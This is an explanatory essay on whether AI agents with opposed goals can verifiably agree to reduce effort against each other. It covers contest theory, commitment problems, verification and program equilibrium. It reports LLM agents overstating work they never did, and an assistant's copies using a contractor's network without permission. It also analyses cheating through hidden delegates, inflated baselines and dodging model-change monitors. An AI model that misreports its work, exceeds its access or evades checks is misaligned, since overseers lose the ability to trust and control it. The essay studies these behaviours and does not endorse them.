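# Can AI agents with opposed goals verifiably agree to stop working against each other?

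## When do opponents gain by standing down?

In a stand-down agreement, two opponents each reduce their efforts against the other. Litigants, lobbyists, advertisers and armies could all use one, since much of each side's effort only offsets the other's. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem for decades, and it now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on somebody's behalf with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents already trade financial assets and recommend actions to military commanders. Agents that work for rival owners will often have opposed goals.

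The basic idea applies to people as well as AI agents. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two coworkers, Rebecca and Christopher, who disagree about a gun-control bill. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting the bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. Each would still most like their own $1,000 to go into the fight, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

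The donors need not have planned to give equal sums. Ord notes that if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could still redirect $1,000 each to charity, leaving Christopher to give $9,000 to gun control. The donors also don't have to agree about how well the charities work. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two $1,000 political gifts together at $500 to their own cause, and should still take the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own lobbyists. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge.com tried to arrange such trades between Republican and Democratic donors. It would have sent the matched money to charities and the surplus to whichever party had raised more. The site closed before anyone could trade. Its founder had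 asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, and the commissioners split 3–3.

The $10,000 case assumes that a dollar for the bill cancels a dollar against it, whatever the totals are. If the outcome instead depends on the ratio of the two budgets, cutting $1,000 from each raises Christopher's side from 91% of the spending to 100%. Rebecca would do better to ask for proportional cuts, such as $5,000 from Christopher and $500 from herself, which would leave the odds unchanged.

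### A contest over a prize of 100

Economists use the word contest for a situation in which each side's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort relative to the other's, and effort is costly. Lawsuits, lobbying, election advertising and wars are among the examples that the economist Luis Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, collects. Take the simplest version, with two agents and a prize worth 100 to each. An agent that spends x against an opponent's y wins with probability x/(x+y), and it pays x whether it wins or loses. Its expected payoff is

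100 · x/(x+y) − x.

If an agent puts in effort x and its opponent puts in y, one more unit of the agent's effort reduces its payoff by 1 but raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x+y)². The agent therefore stops adding effort where (x+y)² = 100y, and the opponent likewise stops where (x+y)² = 100x. Both conditions hold only if x = y, which gives 4x² = 100x and an effort of 25 each. Each agent wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25. Corchón's general formulas for any number of identical contestants give the same figures.

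This pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own effort alone. Against an opponent spending 25, an agent gets 25 if it also spends 25, 24.44 if it drops to 20, and 24.55 if it goes up to 30. The effort of 25 is also each agent's baseline, the effort it would have spent without an agreement.

Together the two agents spend half the value of the prize to get even odds, which they would have at any equal level of effort. For simplicity, suppose each agent can either spend 25 to fight or spend 1 to stand down. If both stand down, each gets 50 − 1 = 49 on average. If only one stands down, the agent that fights wins 25 times in 26 and gets 96.15 − 25 = 71.15 on average, while the other gets 3.85 − 1 = 2.85.

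| Payoffs (first agent, second agent) | Second agent fights | Second agent stands down |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fights | 25, 25 | 71.15, 2.85 |
| First agent stands down | 2.85, 71.15 | 49, 49 |

The table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking one option whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both take it than if neither does. If its opponent fights, an agent gets 25 by fighting and 2.85 by standing down. If its opponent stands down, it gets 71.15 by fighting and 49 by standing down. Fighting is better by 22.15 in either case, so both agents fight. This is the only Nash equilibrium, though each agent would get 24 more if both stood down.

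If an agent could choose any level of effort against an opponent spending 1, it would spend 9, win nine times in ten and collect 81. The most profitable breach of a stand-down agreement is therefore much smaller than open fighting, where each side spends 25, and presumably harder to spot.

The other feature is that standing down costs 1 rather than 0. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) showed that zero effort on both sides can never be an equilibrium when success depends on the ratio of efforts. If neither side spends anything, each has a 50% chance of winning, and either can raise its chance to 100% by spending the smallest amount. Hirshleifer considered this a flaw in the ratio model, because peace between two sides does occur, and proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the efforts. In his worked example,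 also with a prize of 100, a lead of 25 units gives a 73% chance of winning. A side that spent 25 while the other spent nothing would therefore get about 48 (73 minus 25), less than the 50 it would get if neither fought, so mutual peace holds without an agreement.

Whether the ratio form or the difference form fits a real dispute is an empirical question. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an open field with full information, and the difference form to fit clashes where the loser has refuges and the winner tires. Opponents need a stand-down agreement when a small advantage in effort makes a side much more likely to win.

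### Where there is nothing to trade

If effort doesn't reduce an agent's payoff and the agents care only about the prize, each gets 50 whether both fight or both stand down. If only one fights, it gets 96.15 and its opponent gets 3.85. The payoffs always add up to 100, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. Game theorists call such a game constant-sum, and Hammond and colleagues leave failures of cooperation in constant-sum settings out of their survey because mutual gain there is impossible by definition. When effort does reduce payoffs, the total is 98 if both agents stand down, 74 if one does and 50 if neither does. A deal can then benefit both agents because standing down raises the total.

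So the saved effort must be worth something to the agent that saves it, and must not simply be used against the opponent in another way. The two donors could give their saved money to Oxfam, which they both valued. If they had cared only about the bill, they would have had no better use for the money and no reason to talk. In the contest, each agent keeps what it does not spend. But if both agents put their spare 24 units into a second fight against each other, the agreement would only have moved the fight.

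Spite has a similar effect. An agent that subtracts its opponent's payoff from its own values mutual fighting at 25 − 25 = 0 and mutual standing down at 49 − 49 = 0, so it gains nothing by agreeing to stand down. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce vengefulness, or a bias towards zero-sum thinking, by changing AI agents' training data or training process.

Opponents who dislike risk can gain by standing down even when fighting takes no effort. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that two risk-averse states would both prefer some guaranteed division of what they are fighting over to an all-or-nothing gamble, even if the war itself used no resources and did no damage. The agents in the running contest are indifferent to risk, so standing down benefits them only by saving effort.

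Opponents with unequal stakes can both gain by standing down, but the terms have to reflect the stakes. Corchón shows that a contestant does better by competing than by tossing a coin for the prize if it values the prize more than about 2.41 times as highly as its rival does. Suppose the prize is worth 300 to one agent and 100 to the other. In equilibrium they spend 56.25 and 18.75, and the first agent's payoff is 168.75, compared with 150 from a coin toss. It would therefore reject a stand-down agreement that evened the odds, but it should accept one that kept the three-to-one ratio of effort. If the agents spent 3 and 1, for example, their payoffs would be 222 and 24, compared with 168.75 and 6.25 in equilibrium. Because the terms depend on the stakes, each agent has a reason to overstate how much it values the prize.

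### Why rational opponents fight anyway

It is odd that anyone fights when a deal could leave both sides better off, and Fearon put this puzzle at the centre of the study of war. In a simple example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is therefore better for both than war. In general, if a state wins with probability p and war costs it a and its opponent b, measured as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer any division that gives the state a share between p − a and p + b. In the running contest, fighting is worth 25 to each agent, so the range is 25 to 75.

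Fearon gives little weight to indivisible prizes as an explanation for why opponents fail to reach a deal, because the parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A stand-down agreement in the contest is already a lottery of this kind, since one party still wins the whole prize, but the parties spend much less on competing for it.

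He finds two obstacles that can stop even fully rational opponents. One is private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each of the two players is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Rational players with the same information should not disagree so much about their chances, so at least one must know something the other does not. That player could share what it knows, but a weak player would make the same announcement as a strong one. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's forces, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

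In the running contest, the hidden fact might be that effort costs one agent half as much as it costs its opponent. That agent would expect 44.44 from a fight, whereas an ordinary agent in its place would expect 25, so it could hold out for better terms. Every agent would therefore like its opponent to believe it has this advantage.

The other obstacle is the inability to commit, which arises even when nobody has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again does not help, because whoever trusts wrongly may be dead. States face a similar problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that in the $100 example a state wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 25% if it is caught waiting.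 A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split gives both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a war that they start simultaneously, which is worth $30 to each, but neither can rely on the other to stick to the split.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is a commitment problem in this sense. Both agents know every number in it, and both fight. Either could announce that it will stand down, but it loses nothing by making the announcement and gains 22.15 by breaking its word. Neither can make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep.

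Deposits and repeated play are familiar ways to make an agreement to stand down hold. Ord proposes that each party put money in escrow and forfeit it for breaking the deal. In the running example, a deposit of more than 22.15 would make standing down the better choice whatever the opponent did, provided that every breach was detected. If only half were detected, the deposit would have to exceed 44.30. Repeated play can also make standing down the better choice if the parties check on each other along the way. Suppose an agent that cheats once faces an opponent that fights in every later round. Cheating gains the agent 22.15 now but loses it 24 in each of those rounds, so keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 48%.

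Both remedies work only if someone can tell an effort of 1 from an effort of 9 or 25. This is a matter of what Ord calls factual trust. He thinks counterfactual trust, confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal, is harder to establish.

### What is different about AI agents

Fearon's states and Ord's donors cannot let others inspect their reasoning directly, but software can come closer to allowing this. An AI agent's owner can give the other side a copy of the agent, so that they can read its code or run it in a controlled environment to see what it does with and without a deal on offer. The owner can also modify the agent, for instance so that it cannot spend more than 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theory has traditionally studied, and that this brings both new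 opportunities and new difficulties.

These properties affect both obstacles, but researchers have studied one more than the other. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that earlier work showed how computer agents that are transparent to each other can cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas when they have no private information. That work had neglected conflicts caused by private information. Transparency might help there too, because an agent that can prove its effort uses few resources does not need to fight to show it.

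Inspection can hurt the side that allows it. Japan could not show Russia its plan without weakening the plan, and an agent that hands over a working copy of itself lets its opponent search that copy for weaknesses. The opponent also has to know that the copy is genuine and that the owner will not alter the original the next day. Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on commitment and transparency between AI agents as still very much theoretical, and list building practical mechanisms as an open problem.

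## What would each agent have to verify?

Suppose two companies are bidding for the same government contract, worth 100 to each. Each has an AI agent that spends money on winning it, by writing submissions, paying for studies and filing objections to the rival bid. The agents, A and B, agree to stand down, and a week later A sends B the message "I have stopped". B gets what it bargained for only if four things are true:

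- A itself has stopped. It has filed nothing since the deal.
- Nobody else is carrying on the work. A has not passed its draft objections to a copy of itself on another account, or to a lobbying firm.
- Nobody will change A later so that it starts again, for instance by replacing the model it runs on or rewriting its instructions.
- A would have fought without the deal. It had not already run out of money or lost interest in the contract.

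The claims about A's conduct, its helpers and its future require what Ord calls factual trust, because they are all about what A's side actually does. The claim that A would have fought requires counterfactual trust.

### The agent's own report

The easiest evidence to get that A has stopped is A's own statement. This is weak evidence when A is an LLM agent, meaning an agent built on a large language model that can take actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. They compared each agent's final answer with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the answer was misleading because the agent either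 claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Nobody had pressed the agents to lie, and the files were short enough for every model to take in at once.

These agents overstated how much work they had done, whereas a party cheating on a stand-down agreement would understate it. But standing down can itself involve many tasks. If A must withdraw forty pending objections, it might withdraw thirty and report that it has finished, without intending to cheat.

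B should therefore ask for logs. Smyth and colleagues could rely on theirs because they ran each agent in an isolated container and recorded every action, but B would get A's logs from A's owner. B would also need a complete log to confirm that A filed no objections, whereas a single entry is enough to show that an agent opened a file.

### Copies and delegates

Even a complete log of A's actions leaves out what other agents do on A's behalf, and LLM agents routinely delegate work. In the file-review experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, though neither was told to use them or to avoid them.

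Suppose A and B have each agreed to spend 1, and B checks A's accounts and finds that A spent exactly 1. If a copy of A on another account spends 8 more, A's side gets 81 and B gets 9, compared with 49 each if A's side had spent only 1.

It may be unclear which programs the promise covers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

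Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. If the two companies sign the stand-down agreement, thin identity may be enough, since B's owner can then hold A's owner responsible for whatever its software does. If the agents make the promise themselves, somebody has to decide whether the promise also binds A's copies. The article proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could sign contracts and hold property, but its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. B could make its deal with the A-corp, and the promise would then cover every agent spending the A-corp's money. If a helper worked against B without using the certificate, it would still be hard to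 trace to A.

Each further step of delegation makes the owner harder to trace. According to *AI Identity* (2026), existing protocols work well when a user authorises one agent directly, but none in use can prove cryptographically which person authorised which action three or four steps down the chain. Owners may not know what their agents are arranging, either. In one survey, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communications between agents.

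*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that at set points in a delegation chain, an agent should either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. If A accepted that liability, B would not have to show that A knew what its helper was doing, but B would still have to catch the helper and connect it to A. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique, verifiable identifiers for agents, with expiring credentials that agents cannot pass on. These would help B where agents must show credentials before acting, but not where anyone can act anonymously.

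### Changes after the deal

An owner can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas people who sign a contract stay roughly the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (points of access to a model) at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and one of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

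Their test uses the probabilities that a model gives to several candidates for its next token (a word or part of a word), which some providers return along with the token itself. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. The figures fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares each day's averages with the next day's. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks on one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

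B could run this test on A if A's owner gave it access to the probabilities. If the test raised an alarm, B would know that something had changed, but A's owner might only have moved the model to different hardware. The absence of an alarm wouldn't prove much either, because the owner could recognise B's test query and answer it from the old model, or leave the model alone and add new instructions only when A works on the contract.

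An owner can also break the promise by accident. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that deployers have an agent's credentials attested again when the agent or its underlying model changes. A stand-down agreement could include the same rule, but B would need to find out about the change.

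### Would it have fought anyway?

Ord explains the two kinds of trust with another pair of friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to charity, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each needs factual trust that the other is keeping to the deal, and Paul can get some by asking for Victoria's donation receipts. Each also needs counterfactual trust that the other wouldn't have made the change anyway. If Paul was already about to become a vegetarian, Victoria gets nothing in return for her donations.

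Contract law can penalise Paul for secretly eating meat, but Ord thinks that it "seems to be powerless" to secure counterfactual trust. Paul breaks no promise by doing what he agreed to do, even if he would have done it anyway. A longer deal gives the friends more chances to check on each other, which helps with factual trust, but it makes counterfactual trust harder, because it is harder to predict what someone would have been doing years from now than next month. Paul himself can be fairly sure that he was not about to give up meat this year, but not about later years. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in deals lasting a year or so, between friends or people of known good character who can trust each other's honest guesses. Opposed agents are not friends, but they could keep their deals short and renew them often.

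The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *Counterfactual Trust*, points out that ordinary buyers seldom face this problem, since nobody buying milk worries that the shop would have given it away. He thinks that when counterfactual trust matters in ordinary trade, the trade is nearly always extortion. In his example, a neighbour offers, for a payment, not to add a second storey that would block Kaufman's view of the sea. If the neighbour wants the extra floor, but less than Kaufman wants the view, the payment leaves both better off. But Kaufman cannot tell whether the neighbour meant to build or thought of it only to get paid, and he suspects this is why we prohibit such deals.

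Once people can sell a promise to stop doing something, they have a reason to start doing it. Kaufman and Ord both imagine people eating meat so that others will pay them to give it up. Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought were making things worse. Kaufman sees a milder form of this problem in charities, whose donors have to trust that nobody else would have paid for the same work. He thinks good independent evaluation can mostly deal with this, because charities' incentives are not too bad.

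A stand-down agreement is more like the sea view example than the milk example, because B gives something up so that A will not hurt it. But B may know more about A than Kaufman knows about the neighbour. If B knows what the contract is worth to A and what effort costs A, it can work out that A would have spent 25. Counterfactual trust becomes a problem when B is unsure of those figures.

### Asking the agent, or running a copy

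If B asks A what it would have done, A may not know, even if it isn't trying to deceive B. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve models on predicting their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between the predictions and what the models did was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so they showed no special knowledge of themselves. The most advanced models did no better.

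The average behaviour of the other models was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. B might therefore learn more about A by studying similar agents than by asking A, although this average was useless on one of the tests of whether agents follow a policy. The models also described themselves too favourably, giving lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. If fighting looks like bad behaviour, A might understate how hard it would have fought, but it also has a reason to overstate this to get better terms.

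Training may slightly improve a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same training. Other researchers reply that a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model partly described how it behaved before the training.

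Unlike Paul, a software agent can be run on the same case without the deal. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They measured the gap between each model's answers with and without the applicant's race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average gap was 3.85 on their scale. When they told it the facts but asked it to answer as if it didn't know them, the gap grew to 9.24. They then showed the model the answer of a fresh copy that had never seen the facts. It usually adopted that answer, and the gap fell below 3.85.

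B's owner, or someone both sides trust, could run a similar test on A by starting a fresh copy, telling it about the contract but not the deal, and seeing how much it spends. Christian and Mazor did not test the method in bargaining, where it has further weaknesses. A's owner may have built A to spend heavily whenever no deal is on offer, so that a test like this would show a high baseline. Even if A wasn't built that way, the copy shows only what A would do with the budget and instructions it has in the test. Without a deal, A's owner might have cut the budget or dropped the bid.

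### What a false baseline is worth

Suppose A and B each agree to halve their effort. If both would really have spent 25, each now spends 12.5. Each still wins half the time and so gets 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, compared with 25 if they fight.

Now suppose A falsely claims that it would have spent 50. It agrees to halve that to 25, which is what it would have spent anyway, while B cuts its spending to 12.5. A wins two times in three and gets 66.67 − 25 = 41.67 on average. B gets 33.33 − 12.5 = 20.83, less than the 25 it would get without a deal. A has kept to the agreement, so no check on its spending would reveal anything wrong.

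B can lie in the same way. If both claim 50, both go on spending 25 and the deal changes nothing.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B states 25 | B claims 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A states 25 | 37.5, 37.5 | 20.83, 41.67 |
| A claims 50 | 41.67, 20.83 | 25, 25 |

Lying gains an agent 4.17 whatever the other does, so an agreement meant to get the two agents out of one Prisoner's Dilemma has put them into another.

The lie works only if B believes it. An agent with A's true stake would not spend 50 against an opponent spending 25, since that would bring it only 16.67. But an agent that valued the contract at about 241 would spend 50 in equilibrium, and B may be unable to tell whether A is one.

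If the agreement takes last month's spending as the baseline, A can also make the false figure true by spending 50 for a month, like Kaufman's meat-eaters. A loses 8.33 in the month before the deal and gains 4.17 in every month of the deal, so it recovers the loss after two months. Any agreement to cut effort from a baseline therefore needs some way to make exaggeration unprofitable.

### Ceilings instead of cuts

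The agents could instead agree that each will spend at most 12.5. Each would like to spend more, so both spend the full 12.5 and get 37.5, the same as after honest cuts. B then only has to check whether A's side, including its copies and delegates, is spending more than 12.5. B no longer needs to know what A would have spent without the deal, and A gains nothing by claiming a baseline of 50.

A ceiling can raise total spending in other kinds of contest. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows this for an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins outright. A limit on each lobbyist's spending can hold back the one with more at stake, which encourages the other to spend more. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that this does not happen when the chance of winning is proportional to spending, as it is for A and B.

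Whether B should have signed still depends on the baseline. Suppose A had only 12.5 to spend. Without a deal, B's best choice would have been to spend 22.86, for a payoff of 41.79. Under the ceiling, B's payoff is only 37.5. A gives up nothing, and its payoff rises from 22.86 to 37.5 because B spends less. Both agents comply fully, but B is worse off because it cut its spending in return for a limit that A's budget already imposed.

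The level of each ceiling also depends on the baseline. Ceilings of 3 for A and 1 for B would suit them both if the contract were worth 300 to A and 100 to B. If it is worth only 100 to A, but A pretends it is worth 300, A gets 75 − 3 = 72, compared with 49 if each had a ceiling of 1. B gets 24, slightly less than it would have got by fighting. B would still sign, because it would believe A's stake was 300 and so expect only 6.25 from fighting.

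Negotiators discussing troop cuts in central Europe had the same disagreement in the 1970s. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) recounts that the Warsaw Pact first proposed equal percentage cuts, while NATO wanted a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops on each side. The Pact accepted the ceiling in 1978, but the two sides still disagreed by more than 150,000 about how many troops the Pact already had, and so about how many it would have to withdraw.

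## Can programs that read each other's code agree?

Unlike the troop negotiators, the owners of software agents can exchange their agents' full code before the contest starts, and each agent can read the other's code before it acts. Game theorists call this a program game.

In the contest between A and B, the two owners submit their programs at the same time and cannot change them afterwards. Each program reads the other's text and outputs either "fight" or "stand down". The payoffs are the same as before. Each side gets 49 if both stand down and 25 if both fight. If only one side fights, it gets 71.15 and the other gets 2.85.

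A program, by contrast, can make its action depend on the other program's code. So an owner who swaps a peaceful program for a hostile one may also change what the opponent does. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner gains by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described a program whose action depends on the other's code in the 1980s.

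### Standing down only for an exact copy

All three proposed essentially the same program: if the other program's text is identical to this one, stand down; otherwise, fight. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own full text.)

If both owners submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 49. If B's owner submits anything else, A's program fights, and B gets at most 25. Either owner would therefore lose at least 24 by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. It needs no deposit or repeated play, and neither side has to watch what the other does after the programs start.

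The weakness is that the two texts must match exactly. An extra space in one program is enough to make the deal fail, as Oesterheld says in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). So is a harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, fight; otherwise, stand down". Both programs would then fight and get 25 each, although both owners wanted peace and wrote the same rule. Owners can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but probably can't if they write their programs separately or in different years, especially if the programs also have to prepare bids and file objections.

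*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". An owner could add a list of other approved texts, but somebody would have to judge each of them in advance. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether it was safe to cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent.

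### Standing down on proof

The obvious approach, running the opponent's program and copying whatever it does, fails if both owners submit a program that does this. A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on, so neither ever produces an answer.

Barasz and colleagues replaced running with proving. Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version that gives up after a fixed amount of searching. Its name, DupocBot, is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the terms of the contest, it works like this:

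```
DupocBot(k), given the opponent's code:
    for every string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that the opponent
        stands down against DupocBot(k):
            stand down, and stop
    fight
```

A proof in this sense is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it. "This program outputs 'stand down' when given that input" is a mathematical statement, and some statements of this kind are easy to prove. If the opponent's whole program is "stand down", the proof only has to include that fact. But the proof must also fit within DupocBot's length limit. If the limit were ten characters, DupocBot would find no proof and would fight even this opponent.

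No opponent can exploit DupocBot. It stands down only after finding a proof that the opponent will stand down too, and if the rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, the opponent will. DupocBot's owner therefore never ends up with 2.85 while the opponent gets 71.15, and the most an opponent can get is 49.

The same holds if the agents can choose any level of effort. Suppose A's program spends 1 if it can prove that B will spend no more than 1, and otherwise spends 25. If A spent 1, B's most profitable breach would be to spend 9, which would net B 81. But A's program would spend 25 against that breach, so B would net only 17.47.

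When DupocBot meets another DupocBot, both stand down, provided that k is large enough. This is less obvious, because each program stands down only if it can prove that the other will. That looks like the same endless loop as before, except that both searches would eventually run out and both programs would fight. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen. After a few minutes' discussion, about 95% guessed that the programs would fight.

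### Why two DupocBots stand down

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that, for any statement P, if the rules of proof are enough to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they are also enough to prove P.

If the rules are reliable, "if P has a proof, then P is true" holds for every P, but the rules can't prove their own reliability. This limit is closely related to Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So the rules can prove the "if" statement only when there is some particular reason why a proof of P would make P true.

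Two DupocBots both stand down because of how their code works. Let P be the statement "both programs stand down". If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and stand down, which makes P true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem P itself has a proof. Both programs find that proof and stand down.

Critch and colleagues also sketch where the proof of P comes from. In the terms of the contest, the argument goes as follows:

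1. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs stand down."
2. Suppose S has a proof. A proof can be checked line by line, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof that both programs stand down.
3. By their code, the programs stand down if there is a proof that they will. So if S has a proof, both programs stand down. But that is exactly what S says, so these three steps have proved S.
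4. S therefore has a proof, and so both programs stand down.

The argument is finite, and neither program has to run the other. The loop that most of the audience expected never starts.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some length, say k characters. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem with such a limit. The argument can be written out once for all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k then mainly means writing down that number, which takes few characters (a billion has only ten digits). The proof therefore fits within k characters once k is above some threshold. Critch and colleagues leave open how large that threshold is in practice.

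The argument requires only that each program stands down if it finds a proof that the other will. Barasz and colleagues show that two such programs cooperate even if their owners write them in different programming languages or use somewhat different rules of proof. The search limits can differ too, as long as both are large enough.

Critch and colleagues also describe a variant that doesn't require certainty. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least some probability q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 95%, two of these programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

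They also suggest a version for human institutions. Two institutions each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each inspects the other's rules and staff. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each can see that the other has read the statement, so each cooperates, as its policy requires. The statement is not a contract and sets no penalty. Its prediction is circular but makes itself true, much as the proof about DupocBot does.

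### A friendlier program that does worse

Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to fighting. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of DupocBot called CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It stands down by default and fights only if it finds a proof that the opponent will fight. It seems friendlier than DupocBot because it doesn't need proof to stand down and never fights an opponent that stands down.

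Yet when k is large, two CupodBots fight each other and get 25 each. If there is a short proof that both will fight, both searches find it and both programs fight. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. If k were too small for any proof to fit, they would stand down and get 49 each, so in this case being better able to read each other's code leaves both sides worse off. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to first switch from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's.

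They suspected that if the two programs met, DupocBot would fight and CupodBot would stand down, but they could not prove it. A symmetry argument nearly works. Each program is the other with the two actions swapped, so they should do opposite things, and DupocBot must be the one that fights because no opponent can exploit it. The argument is incomplete because the rules of proof might not be symmetric between the two actions. A proof about fighting might fit within k characters when the matching proof about standing down did not.

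Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. They extended ordinary arithmetic with a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The symmetry argument then works, so DupocBot fights and CupodBot stands down, whatever the value of k. In the contest, DupocBot's owner would get 71.15 and CupodBot's 2.85. The result covers only this proof system.

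Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines. LLM agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but Lean checked every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the agents to have done the proofs correctly.

The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. In one, DupocBot faces a program that fights only if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. That program finds no such proof, so it stands down. DupocBot stands down only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that the other program's search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open question in logic. If it does, both sides get 49. If not, DupocBot fights, and the other side gets 2.85 despite standing down.

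### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to running the opponent's program and gives a simple way to stop the endless loop. Its proposed program stands down with a small probability e, without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies what the opponent does.

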